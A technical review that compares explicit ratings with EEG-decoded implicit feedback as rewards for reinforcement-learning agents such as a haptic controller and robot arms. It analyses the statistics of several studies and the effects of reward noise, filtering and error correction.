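Suppose a person's positive ratings follow a bell curve around 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and their negative ratings average 3. Half of the positive ratings lie between the two averages, and 34% lie between 8 and 9. A rating of 9 therefore gets a weight of 1 + 0.50 + 0.34 = 1.84.

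For ratings on the near side, the formula subtracts the first share instead of adding it, so a 7 gets 1 − 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. Oddly, a 7.9 gets only 0.54, even though it is higher praise than a 7.

To test the filter, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. They scored each run with the robot's own reward for reaching the button, which could range from −50 to 14.

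| Feedback used for training | How far the average score fell below STEADY's |
|---|---|
| Good or bad buttons | 4.22 |
| Numbers, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Numbers, converted to good if above 5 | 4.99 |
| Numbers, converted to good if above the average of the last 20 | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The comparison with unfiltered numbers is the best controlled, because both sets of agents learned from the same people's ratings. Unfiltered numbers did no better than the buttons, so a finer scale helped only after processing.

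Using the average of the last 20 ratings adapts fastest to a change in standards, but this method had the lowest scores. This may be because it inevitably counts some moves as bad, even during a run of good ones.

The study covered one robot task, and people rated recorded clips rather than an agent they were training. The touch controller would probably gain less from STEADY. TAMER performs poorly without negative feedback, whereas a bandit algorithm only compares averages, so it doesn't need a boundary between good and bad.

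### What better instruments can fix

People who favour ratings can reply that much of this inconsistency comes from the instrument, which designers can change. The evidence for this is strongest for sliders. A designer can remove the starting point by hiding the handle until the user touches the scale. When *Where Should I Start?* tested this, few people left questions unanswered on scales with 7 or 21 points, but more did on scales with 101. A 21-point slider therefore looks like a good compromise. Its steps of 0.05 are still much finer than the error of about 0.15 in people's ratings.

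Another fix is to ask people whether each experience was better than the last. A slow change in their standards affects both experiences almost equally, so it cancels out. Ji and Chen provide some support for this, since their agents performed worse without the five-second windows, and also when small differences no longer counted as ties.

But comparisons are noisy too. In the chatbot study, people preferred the same reply 68% of the time after three days, as would happen if each answer had about a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority of five independent answers would then be right 94% of the time. For slight preferences, each answer has about a 29% chance of being wrong, and a majority of five would be right 85% of the time. The touch controller's user would also have to feel two settings for every answer.

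Comparisons and ratings may favor different options. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. A designer who replaces the rating slider with comparisons may therefore be measuring something slightly different.

The STEADY experiment supports rescaling each person's ratings, but it also suggests that the rescaling method matters. Subtracting a user's average and dividing by their standard deviation would stop a cautious rater from causing extra exploration. It doesn't remove drift within a session, and it needs enough ratings to estimate the user's range.

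Designers can also ask people to rate things again. In *Rate it again* (RecSys 2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues proposed using repeated ratings to reduce noise before a recommender system learns from them. The touch controller has only four settings, so it gets repeated ratings anyway. It can estimate random noise by comparing ratings of the same setting made close together in time, and drift by comparing those made far apart.

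*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a similar design to study learning, with annotators labelling the same texts before and after their main work. The controller could play the setting with neither sound nor vibration every 20 trials as a reference, and subtract any change in that setting's rating from the other ratings. In the drift example, late ratings of this setting are 0.10 higher than early ones. Subtracting 0.10 from every late rating puts sound at 0.70 and vibration at 0.65, which is the correct order.

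This correction assumes that ratings of all settings drift equally. In the brushing experiment with mixed speeds, only ratings of the favourite declined, so a reference setting would have shown no change. The controller also should not correct for that kind of decline, because a user who has grown tired of a vibration really does like it less.

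## What direct comparisons of the two found

People's ratings drift and decoders make mistakes, so it isn't obvious whether an agent should learn from explicit ratings or implicit signals. Testing this requires running the same learning algorithm on both and comparing what it learns. The experiments closest to this are small, and their data don't fully support some of their conclusions.

### The touch controller with ratings and with brain signals

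The touch controller comes from an experiment that made this comparison. For *Neuroadaptive haptics*, Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues recruited 14 people. The first five only did the calibration, and the researchers excluded one more because the EEG hardware failed, so the results for the controller come from eight people. Each of them did three blocks of trials:

1. In the calibration block, they picked up and placed a virtual object 140 times, 35 times with each of the four settings, in random order. After each trial, they used the slider to rate how consistent the experience seemed with the real world. The researchers then fitted a decoder to that person's recordings and ratings.
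2. In the explicit block, they rated every trial, and the controller used the slider value as its reward.
3. In the implicit block, they rated nothing, and the controller used the decoder's score.

Some participants did the implicit block before the explicit one, to balance out order effects. The controller chose settings using a mix of epsilon-greedy and upper-confidence-bound selection, with an altered update rule, and stopped once it had picked the same setting five times in a row. Several runs ended after 25 to 30 trials. A run counted as correct if the controller ended on the setting the person had rated highest on average during calibration.

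| | Correct with brain signals | Wrong with brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with ratings | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong with ratings | 1 | 4 |

The controller found the preferred setting for three of the eight people with ratings and for two with brain signals. If it had ignored its rewards and guessed, it would have been right for two of the eight on average. The probability that guessing is right for exactly k people is:

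P(k) = (8 choose k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ

Guessing has a probability of 0.10 of being right for nobody, 0.27 for one person and 0.31 for two, so it has a 32% chance of being right for three or more. The controller would have needed at least five correct runs out of eight to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level. Even if its true success rate at finding the right setting were 60%, an experiment of this size would produce five or more correct runs only 59% of the time.

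The comparison between the two channels is weaker still, because it depends on the three people for whom they gave different results. Ratings worked better for two of them and brain signals for one, the most even split possible among three people.

Guessing may also be too low a standard. On average, participants rated vibration highest and sound lowest, a statistically significant difference. A controller that always chose vibration, without using feedback, might have been right for more than two people.

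A run counted as correct if the controller found the setting with the highest average rating in the calibration block, so the answer was already clear from those 140 ratings. The implicit channel therefore needed more ratings than the explicit one used in a typical run, and the controller still usually failed to find that setting. A decoder is useful only if it works after calibration in situations the ratings didn't cover, such as a new set of vibrations or another day, and the experiment didn't test this.

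### Why the equivalence test settled nothing

Gehrke and colleagues also compared how many trials the controller took to stop. They expected the two channels to be equally fast, so they used an equivalence test. This test starts from the assumption that the channels differ by at least a chosen amount, in this case five trials, and can provide evidence that the real difference is smaller. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference, so it can only provide evidence that the channels differ.

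The average difference was zero, but it varied greatly from person to person, with a standard deviation of 11.6 trials. The standard error of the average was therefore 11.6/√8 = 4.1, and the test statistic was:

t = 5 / 4.1 = 1.22

With eight people, t has to be at least 1.89 for an equivalence test to be significant at the 0.05 level. The reported p-value of 0.26 fits a two-sided test. An equivalence test uses the one-sided value, which is about 0.13 and still well above 0.05.

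The 90% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −7.8 to +7.8 trials. It includes zero, so the data don't show a difference, but they don't show equivalence either, because the interval would have to lie entirely between −5 and +5. The data are also consistent with either channel being seven trials slower, about a quarter of a typical run. If the true difference is zero and people vary this much, a study would need nearly 50 participants for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

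Equal speed alone wouldn't have meant much, because a controller that stops after 27 trials is no better than one that stops after 35 if both stop on the wrong setting.

### "Comparable" in the preprint, "poor" in the journal

Gehrke and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2025, revised it in May and published the journal version in August. The main results are the same in both, but the researchers describe them very differently:

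| Result | Preprint | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 and 2 of 8 correct | "comparable across feedback sources" | "poor performance" |
| Decoder F1 score of 0.8 | "reliable classification" | "informative yet noisy classification" |
| Failed equivalence test | "there was a difference in convergence time" | "does not imply a meaningful difference" |

The two channels were "comparable" in that the controller did about equally badly with both. Neither clearly beat guessing, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that the preprint's abstract draws from it, that neural feedback can effectively guide personalization. The journal version puts the success rate at around 25%, but the actual count is 5 of 16 runs, or 31%. Guessing would do at least that well 37% of the time.

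The journal version's discussion also interprets the equivalence test correctly, although one sentence in its results section still describes the failed test as evidence of a difference. The journal version is the best one to cite for this experiment, and its discussion is more reliable than that sentence.

### What was wrong with the rewards

The researchers blame the poor results partly on unstable ratings. During calibration, ratings of two settings rose over time. The average correlation between trial number and rating was 0.25 for the plain setting, which had neither sound nor vibration, and 0.15 for vibration. If a person's ratings of one setting have a standard deviation of 0.15, these correlations correspond to rises of about 0.13 and 0.08 over the block. The evidence for this drift is modest, because the p-values were 0.031 and 0.04 and neither result would remain significant after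 a strict correction for testing four settings.

If the drift is real and differs between settings, the plain setting would be a poor reference for correcting the others.

Drift in the ratings could also have affected the decoder. The researchers split each person's ratings at the median and trained the decoder to tell the top half, "match", from the bottom half, "mismatch". If ratings of the plain setting rose over time, early trials with it would land in the bottom half more often than late ones. The decoder could then partly learn signs of time passing, such as tiredness or drying gel, instead of the user's opinion.

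Gehrke and colleagues also suggest that the slider's central starting point pulled ratings toward the middle and made the settings look more alike, so that a better slider would improve the controller's results. This is only true if the pull reduced the differences between settings more than it reduced the random error. The pull also can't explain much of the failure with brain signals, because a median split only uses the order of the ratings, and moving them all proportionally closer to 0.5 wouldn't change which trials count as "match".

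The decoder's F1 score of 0.8 sounds good but is weak evidence. F1 combines precision, the share of "match" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real matches that the decoder finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A decoder that answers "match" every time finds all the matches, so its recall is 1. If half the trials are matches, its precision is 0.5, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. An F1 score of 0.8 should therefore be compared with 0.67, which a decoder can reach without any information about the user.

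The decoder's average accuracy was 0.7, where chance is 0.5 if the classes are balanced. But the reported F1 score is too high for balanced classes, because an accuracy of 0.70 would then allow an F1 score of at most 1/(2 − 0.70) = 0.77. Either rounding explains the gap, or the classes weren't balanced after the researchers removed bad trials. Balance matters because if two-thirds of the trials had been matches, always answering "match" would give an accuracy of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.80.

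The reported accuracy may also be too high. Each trial provided 640 measurements, from 64 electrodes in ten time windows. The researchers describe choosing the measurements that best separated the two classes in each person's trials before dividing those trials into training and test sets. They also tried 19 numbers of measurements and kept the number that gave the highest accuracy. Using the test trials to choose measurements can produce above-chance accuracy even from random data, because some measurements will separate any set of trials by luck.

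No one knows how accurate the decoder was when it mattered, because users didn't rate anything in the implicit block.

### Key presses and brain signals in a robot task

Vukelić, Bui and colleagues compared explicit and implicit feedback in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (2023), using a task with a right answer. A simulated robot arm had to carry a block around a wall to a target. Before each movement, an arrow showed the best direction, so participants only had to notice whether the arm followed it. Three people gave feedback through brain signals, and three others pressed "y" for a correct movement and "n" for an incorrect one.

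The robot learned in three stages:

1. The people in the brain-signal group watched 400 movements, half of them deliberately wrong, while wearing a cap with 20 dry electrodes. Vukelić and colleagues used the recordings to train a decoder for each person.
2. Each person in both groups supplied 1,000 judgements as the arm tried to reach the target. A neural network learned from these judgements to predict which movements people would approve of.
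3. A separate algorithm then learned the task from a reward that it received for reaching the target. When it explored, it made the movement that the first network recommended instead of a random one. It explored less and less, and after 125,000 steps it no longer used the network.

The researchers also trained a second version of the network for each keyboard user, with software flipping 30% of the key presses to imitate an imperfect decoder.

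The robot's score was its success rate, weighted by how direct its route was. A robot that always reached the target but took twice as many steps as necessary would score 0.5. The last stage was repeated ten times for each version.

| Source of feedback | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signals, decoder AUC 0.77 | 0.587 | 0.570–0.606 |
| Brain signals, decoder AUC 0.65 | 0.332 | 0.137–0.539 |
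| Brain signals, decoder AUC 0.53 | 0.603 | 0.459–0.693 |
| Keyboard user 1 | 0.653 | 0.620–0.679 |
| Keyboard user 1, 30% flipped | 0.691 | 0.666–0.715 |
| Keyboard user 2 | 0.618 | 0.577–0.655 |
| Keyboard user 2, 30% flipped | 0.475 | 0.264–0.658 |
| Keyboard user 3 | 0.628 | 0.589–0.658 |
| Keyboard user 3, 30% flipped | 0.674 | 0.594–0.724 |
| No human feedback | 0.228 | 0.053–0.405 |

AUC is the area under the curve, with chance at 0.5.

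Vukelić and colleagues conclude that brain signals worked about as well as explicit feedback. Average scores were 0.51 for brain signals, 0.63 for the keyboard and 0.61 for the keyboard with flipped answers. All three people who used the keyboard without flipped answers scored higher than all three who used brain signals. If the channels were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the keyboard was better.

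The intervals in the table don't help much with this question, because they show how much the score varied when the researchers retrained the robot on the same person's feedback, not how much it would vary with different people. With three people per group, a difference between channels can't be distinguished from a difference between individuals.

The keyboard's advantage may also be larger in short sessions. With accurate key presses, the robot began reaching the target earlier in training, though by long routes, and the other versions caught up later. A robot can practise in simulation for 8,000 attempts, but a person using the touch controller won't repeat a grab thousands of times.

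### Does learning follow decoding quality?

In the table, the decoder closest to chance led to the highest of the three brain-signal scores, and the decoder with an AUC of 0.65 led to the lowest. This seems to contradict Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, who say that using error-related potentials as feedback depends heavily on detecting them reliably in single trials. Flipping 30% of the key presses also did no obvious harm for two of the three keyboard users.

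One explanation is that the AUC figures are imprecise. The researchers tested each decoder on only 60 trials, 15% of the 400 calibration trials. With 30 trials of each class, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.075, so the decoder that scored 0.53 could have a true AUC of up to about 0.68. The order of the two weaker decoders is therefore uncertain. A decoder can also do better or worse in the later stage than it did in calibration.

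But if that decoder was close to chance, its judgements contained almost no information. Under standard assumptions, an AUC of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. The information in a yes-or-no judgement with accuracy p is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is 0.0016 at 52% and 0.16 at 70%. A thousand judgements from this decoder would then contain about as much information as ten from a keyboard with 30% of the answers flipped. Ten such judgements would be unlikely to raise the robot's score from 0.23 to 0.60.

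The improvement could then have come from something other than the feedback. A network that recommends the same movement whenever the arm is in the same position makes exploration more consistent. An arm that keeps going in one direction may reach the target more often than one that moves at random, even if the direction is unrelated to the feedback. The researchers could have tested this by training a network on coin flips instead of feedback. Without that control, it isn't clear how much the human feedback contributed to any of the scores.

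Vukelić and colleagues suggest that a lack of engagement could explain one participant's poor result, by weakening the error response and making it harder to decode. This is plausible in general, but the robot with the lowest score had the second-best decoder.

The results therefore don't justify ignoring decoding quality. They come from three people, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that quality matters, since feedback decoded with about 51% accuracy didn't help their robot arm learn. Vukelić's results do show that an agent's final score can be a poor measure of its feedback when it also has another reward to learn from. The touch controller has no other reward, so with an uninformative decoder it would have nothing to learn from.

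### Answers and brain signals about a distorted arm

Two studies of virtual bodies used nearly the same learning algorithm, one with explicit answers and the other with decoded signals. In both, people moved a tennis ball to follow or reach a target while the software pulled their virtual hand towards the target. The agent chose among 17 strengths of distortion, from 0 to 10, to find the strongest that a person would accept.

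Porssut and colleagues analysed results from 21 people. After each trial, participants were asked whether they had felt at any point that the virtual body wasn't theirs. They answered yes or no by pointing a cursor with their head and holding down a trigger for about two seconds. The agent used majority voting to correct unusual answers and settled on an average threshold of 1.93.

The researchers compared this with a staircase, a standard method in perception research that lowers the distortion when people notice it and raises it when they don't. The staircase's average threshold was higher, at 2.75.

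| Measure | Learning agent | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of noticed distortions that were above the threshold | 74% | 62% |
| Share of distortions above the threshold that people noticed | 67% | 73% |
| Share of all answers that fit the threshold | 65% | 67% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. It means people were less likely to notice a distortion the agent had classified as acceptable. About a third of the answers didn't fit the threshold the agent had learned from them (last row), even though people were answering a simple question about something they had just experienced.

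Iwane and colleagues (2024) then replaced the answers with brain signals. Their 37 participants were in three groups. People in the first two groups each spent 300 trials calibrating a personal decoder. It classified the brain's response at a fixed moment in each movement for the first group (14 people), and monitored the response throughout the movement for the second (12 people). The 11 people in the third group did no calibration. They used a general decoder trained on the other two groups, once with the fixed-moment method and once with whole-movement monitoring.

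The decoders learned to distinguish movements with strong distortion from movements without any. The labels came from the software's record of what it had done, so they contained no rating errors. The personal decoders reached an AUC of 0.97 at a fixed moment and 0.89 over the whole movement. Detecting strong distortion was much easier than decoding whether a user likes a vibration.

After each movement, participants still reported whether the virtual body had moved exactly like them and whether it had felt like their own, although the agent didn't use these answers. This made it possible to compare the decoder with the answers on the same trials, which neither Gehrke's nor Vukelić's experiment did during learning. The decoders agreed with both answers more often than chance in all four conditions. Agreement was highest for personal decoders at a fixed moment and lowest for the general decoder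 over the whole movement.

From the answers, Iwane and colleagues also calculated the distortion that each person noticed half the time and the distortion at which they rejected the body half the time. The averages were:

| Decoder | Noticed | Rejected | Agent's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, fixed moment | 1.20 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| Personal, whole movement | 1.40 | 2.84 | 1.94 |
| General, fixed moment | 1.36 | 2.26 | 3.93 |
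| General, whole movement | 1.77 | 2.18 | 2.95 |

With personal decoders, the agent settled on distortions that people typically noticed but still accepted. Iwane and colleagues emphasise that the agent's thresholds of 1.96 and 1.94 are nearly identical to the 1.93 that the earlier study found with explicit answers. This is the best result for brain signals in any of these comparisons, and it came from live sessions in which the decoder's output was the agent's only reward.

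But the matching averages come from different people, who made slightly different movements and answered differently worded questions. Allowing for the spread in both studies, the true averages could differ by about 0.6 in either direction. Matching averages also don't show that the agent found the right threshold for each person, which is the purpose of adapting to them. In the first group, the thresholds at which people rejected the body had a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 0.7 for the agent's thresholds. Some of the larger spread is probably estimation error, but an agent that gave everyone roughly the same distortion would also produce this pattern.

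The general decoder saved each user about 90 minutes of calibration but gave worse results. The agent's thresholds were well above the level at which people rejected the virtual body, so many people would have found the distortion it chose unacceptable. Iwane and colleagues report no significant difference between the three thresholds in either condition with this decoder, but as with the touch controller, a non-significant result from a small group doesn't show that the values are the same. For the fixed moment, the p-value was 0.061 with only 11 people, and the agent's threshold was 1.67 above the one for rejection.

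### Comparisons with programmed rewards

Several studies from 2025 compared brain signals with rewards that a designer had programmed. The latest, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025), compares three rewards for a robot: a sparse one, a dense one that gives guidance throughout the task, and one that includes decoded brain signals. For several people, agents with the brain-signal reward did about as well late in training as those with the dense reward, though the agents took slightly less direct routes. Agents also improved with some of the weaker decoders, and the study concludes that decoding often only needs to be better than chance.

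The two robot-arm studies based on recordings of twelve people made similar comparisons. Kim and colleagues found faster learning with some moderately accurate decoders, which fits Vukelić's results.

These studies support using brain signals when the alternative is a reward that arrives too rarely to learn from. They don't show whether brain signals are better or worse than ratings, because none of the agents learned from ratings. A dense programmed reward can't stand in for ratings, because human raters make mistakes and get tired. If the same people had pressed a key after each wrong movement, the agent might have learned faster than it did from their brain signals, or the effort might have made them careless.

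Corrupting the decoder's output, as Santaniello and colleagues did, would also show how agents perform with a meaningless signal, which would be a good check on the results with weak decoders.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would have everyone use both channels, with the order decided at random, because people differ too much for small separate groups to be informative. For the touch controller, it could work like this:

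1. Calibrate the decoder on one set of vibrations and sounds, and test both channels on a different set. The calibration ratings then can't reveal the answer in advance.
2. Run the controller for the same number of trials with ratings, with brain signals and with a sham reward, such as decoder scores recorded from another user. The sham shows how often the controller finds the favourite without any information about this person.
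3. In the brain-signal condition, ask for ratings after a random tenth of the trials and keep them from the controller. This measures the decoder's accuracy in live use and detects drift.
4. Afterwards, let the user try the settings in pairs, without labels, and choose the one they would keep. Repeat each pair several times.

The last step provides a standard that doesn't come from either channel. In Gehrke's experiment, slider ratings defined the right answer, which probably favoured the controller that learned from the slider. Users' choices are noisy too, but having users repeat them shows how noisy they are and whether a user has a favourite. Choosing the second-best setting shouldn't count against the controller if the user can't tell it from the best.

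The experiment would need far more than eight people. Suppose ratings lead to the right setting for 70% of users and brain signals for 50%, and success with one is independent of success with the other. The experiment would then need about 96 people for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If both channels instead succeed for 60% of users, it would need about 180 people to show that their success rates are within 15 percentage points of each other. Measuring how much worse the chosen setting is than the user's favourite, instead of only whether they match, should reduce these numbers because it uses more information from each person.

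The researchers should also report how much of the user's time each channel takes, including calibration. A decoder that does slightly worse than ratings could still be the better choice if one calibration lasts for months, but not if users have to repeat it every day.

An easier first test could use existing data. All 14 of Gehrke's participants wore electrodes while they rated 140 trials, so each trial has both a rating and a brain recording. Software could replay these trials to two simulated controllers. Whenever a controller chose vibration, it would receive the next recorded trial with vibration. One controller's reward would be the rating, and the other's would be a score from a decoder fitted only to other trials. Repeating this thousands of times with the trials in different orders would show whether the decoder's scores are informative enough to find the favourite setting in 30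 trials. The replay couldn't show how people respond to a controller that keeps repeating one setting, or whether their brain responses change when they aren't about to give a rating.

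## How much error a learner can bear, and what filtering does

Whether a decoder can find a user's favourite setting in 30 trials depends on how often it is wrong, and on whether it is wrong equally often for every setting. The effect is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no reward. Suppose each grab is either good or bad for the user, and the controller receives 0 if the decoder detects an error response and 1 if it doesn't. A *false alarm* turns a good grab into a 0, at a rate of e₀. A *miss* turns a bad grab into a 1, at a rate of e₁. If a share p of the grabs with a setting are good, that setting's average reward is:

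average reward = p(1 − e₀) + (1 − p)e₁ = e₁ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p

### How errors shrink the gap between settings

If two settings have the same error rates, e₁ cancels out when the controller compares their average rewards, and the true difference between the settings is multiplied by 1 − e₀ − e₁. Suppose sound is good on 80% of grabs and vibration on 70%, and both error rates are 30%. The average reward is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 for sound and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58 for vibration. Sound is still ahead, but by 0.04 instead of 0.10.

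The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of trials, so a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many trials to detect. The factor 1 − e₀ − e₁ is also twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a decoder's balanced accuracy is enough to estimate the cost:

| Balanced accuracy | Gap shrinks to | Trials needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 82% | 1.5 times |
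| 80% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 60% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The gesture-learning robot of Kim, Kirchner and colleagues is at the top of this table, which helps explain how it could learn within 90 movements. Below 50%, the factor is negative and the controller prefers the worse setting.

The multipliers are slightly too low for settings that users usually like, because wrong readings also make the rewards more variable. To have a 90% chance of ranking sound above vibration, the controller would need about 61 readings of each if none were wrong, and 492 of each at 70% balanced accuracy. At three seconds per grab, collecting 492 readings of each would take 49 minutes for these two settings alone.

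Strong preferences are easier to detect. If one setting is good on 90% of grabs and another on 40%, about 19 readings of each are enough when the readings are 70% accurate. But a session of 25 to 30 grabs, as in many of the touch experiment's runs, allows only about seven readings per setting. With seven, the controller would rank these two settings correctly only about 78% of the time.

A learner can still tolerate more error than a system that acts on every reading, because it can average readings before acting on them. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an early brain-controlled speller that cancelled a letter whenever it detected an error response. The cancelling brought no improvement, and the speller's developers blamed inaccurate decoding. If such a speller picks the right letter 80% of the time, but wrongly flags 30% of correct letters and misses 30% of wrong ones, out of 100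 letters it deletes 24 correct ones and only 14 wrong ones.

The review also covers a cursor experiment with three people and an average decoding accuracy of 76%. In an offline analysis, about 40 trials were enough to learn which way the cursor should move. Every move was clearly right or wrong, so the gap started at 1, and decoding errors shrank it only to about 0.52. With the same decoder, the touch user's gap of 0.10 would shrink to 0.05.

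### Error rates that differ between settings

The ranking is only reliable if the error rates are similar for all settings. Suppose the vibration motor disturbs the recording and makes error responses harder to detect. On grabs with vibration, false alarms fall to 20% and misses rise to 40%. The decoder's balanced accuracy is still 70%, but the average reward for vibration is now 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.68, while the average for sound is still 0.62. The controller settles on vibration, and more trials make this mistake more likely.

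Random errors have already reduced sound's lead to 0.04, so a much smaller disturbance would be enough for vibration to overtake it. False alarms would only have to fall, and misses rise, by just over four percentage points. A noisy decoder is therefore also more vulnerable to bias.

*Neuroadaptive haptics* tried to remove the motor's interference by subtracting the average voltage in the first 50 milliseconds after the grab from the later measurements, and by filtering out frequencies above 15 Hz. These steps remove a constant offset and fast interference, but not a slower disturbance that changes over the next half-second.

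Even with a clean recording, the brain responds to the vibration itself. Suppose users rate 60% of vibrating grabs as a match and 40% of the others. A decoder that answers "match" whenever it detects vibration would be right 60% of the time without any information about what the user thought of a particular grab. Testing the decoder separately on each setting could show this with enough trials, but each setting had at most 35 calibration trials, or about 17 good and 17 bad ones. An error rate of 30% measured on 17 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the test couldn't detect a shift of four points.

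Equal error rates aren't enough either if the possible rewards differ between options. In the experiment by Porssut and colleagues, a distortion of strength G earned +G if the person accepted it and −G if they didn't. Suppose someone rejects a distortion of 2 on 25% of trials and a distortion of 4 on 60%, and a decoder misses half of these rejections but never raises a false alarm:

| Distortion | Average reward without errors | Average reward with half the rejections missed |
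|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.0 | 2 × (0.875 − 0.125) = 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.8 | 4 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 1.6 |

The agent now chooses the distortion that the person usually rejects. This may partly explain why the general decoder in *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials* (Iwane, Porssut and colleagues, 2024) led to much stronger distortions than the personal decoders did. The general decoder's probabilities also covered a narrower range, and the researchers suggest recalibrating its threshold for reporting an error.

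### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a designer knows the error rates, it is possible to undo their average effect. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a corrected one. For rewards of 0 and 1, their formula simplifies to:

corrected reward = (observed reward − e₁) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With both error rates at 30%, an observed 1 becomes 1.75 and an observed 0 becomes −0.75. A good grab then earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, as they would without errors.

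The correction makes the gap 2.5 times as wide but increases the random noise by the same factor, so it doesn't save any trials. Wang, Liu and Li prove an upper limit on the number of samples their learner needs. For two reward levels, this limit grows with 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)², the same inverse square as before. The variance of the corrected reward grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1.

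If the error rates are the same for every setting, the corrected rewards rank the settings in the same order as the raw ones. For the touch controller, the correction changes only the scale of the rewards, and therefore how much the controller explores. In a bandit problem, the same is true of the reward values that designers choose for a detected error and for no error. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list systems that use −1 and +1, 0 and +1, or −0.25 and +1.

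The correction is more useful when the error rates differ between settings and the designer knows the rates for each one. In the example with the disturbed recording, it changes vibration's 0.68 to (0.68 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.70 and sound's 0.62 to (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.80, which correctly ranks sound above vibration. Using separate rates for each setting goes beyond the published method, which uses one set of error rates for all situations.

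For rewards with more than two levels, the method uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability that each true reward appears as each observed one. It multiplies the list of reward levels by the inverse of this matrix to get the corrected rewards. A continuous score must first be divided into intervals. Narrower intervals preserve more detail but require more error rates (20 for five levels and 90 for ten). *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix so that observed rewards can stay continuous, and points out that such errors can change which behaviour is best.

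Designers rarely know the error rates, so Wang, Liu and Li also estimate them during learning. For each action in each situation, their agent treats the most common observed reward as the true one and counts how often the others appear. They acknowledge that this only works if the true reward for an action is always the same. With the touch controller, a user who likes vibration on 70% of grabs and has a perfect decoder produces the same rewards as a user who always likes it and has a decoder with 30% false alarms. The method would treat the first user's real dislikes as errors.

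The method works well on tasks that meet its assumptions. In one test, a simulated cart balancing a pole earned +1 at every step, but noise changed some of these rewards to −1. At a high noise level, a standard Q-learning agent scored 56.6 out of 200 with the noisy rewards, 177.6 with rewards corrected using known error rates, and 172.1 with rewards corrected using estimated ones. If more than half of the rewards change sign, the average reward per step is negative, so an agent that learns from uncorrected rewards can earn more by letting the pole fall.

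Results on Atari games were less consistent. With 30% noise and estimated error rates, the correction raised scores by an average of 81% across five games, but the score in one game fell from 409 to 262. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

### Averaging with a learning rate

Most controllers already have one filter, the learning rate α, which gives each older reward less weight. If α is fixed and each reward has independent noise with variance σ², the noise variance in the estimate settles at:

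α²σ² × (1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = σ² × α/(2 − α)

The table sets the noise that remains against the delay in following a real change:

| α | Share of noise variance left | Equivalent plain average | Trials of a setting to close 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 rewards | 4 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 9 rewards | 11 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 rewards | 22 |

These trials must all use the same setting. If the controller divides its trials equally among four settings, it needs 88 trials to adjust to a change when α is 0.1.

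If α falls during the session, as in Porssut and colleagues' study, it has to fall at the right speed. Their formula subtracts log₁₀(t + 1)/40 from α after trial t. α starts at 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.001 after about 22 trials, before the agent has tried each of its 17 distortions twice. From then on, each reward moves the estimate only a thousandth of the way toward that reward's value. The touch controller used the same schedule. If it also applied the reductions cumulatively, the last few rewards in a run of 25 to 30 trials had almost no effect.

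### Majority voting

A controller can also collect several yes-or-no readings of a setting and use the most common one. If five independent readings are each wrong 30% of the time, at least three are wrong with probability:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16

The vote almost halves the error rate, but it reduces five readings to one. By the earlier rule that the information in a reading with accuracy p is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², the vote contains 57% as much information as the five separate readings. Averaging the readings, unlike voting, preserves the difference between a three-to-two majority and a unanimous one.

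Voting works much better for questions with one true answer, such as whether a robot moved left, than for a setting that the user likes on some grabs and not on others. Suppose again that sound is good on 80% of grabs and vibration on 70%, but this time the decoder is perfect. A majority vote over 21 readings would come out as "good" 99.9% of the time for sound and 97.4% for vibration. The gap between them would shrink from 0.10 to 0.025, and more readings would shrink it further.

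Porssut and colleagues used voting to correct individual answers. In their example, a person has experienced a distortion four times and noticed it once. If they notice it on the fifth trial, the agent changes the answer to "not noticed". This protects the agent from accidental answers, but it also delays its response to a real change. After ten trials on which the person noticed a distortion, they would have to miss it about ten times before the vote could change. If the agent stored its corrected answers as the history, the vote would never change.

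According to the paper's abstract, voting makes the agent handle noise better than the staircase method does. But the paper reports no test that added known amounts of noise or compared the same agent with and without voting. The simulations compared three exploration methods. In the experiment with people, the agent differed from the staircase method in its rewards and exploration as well as its voting.

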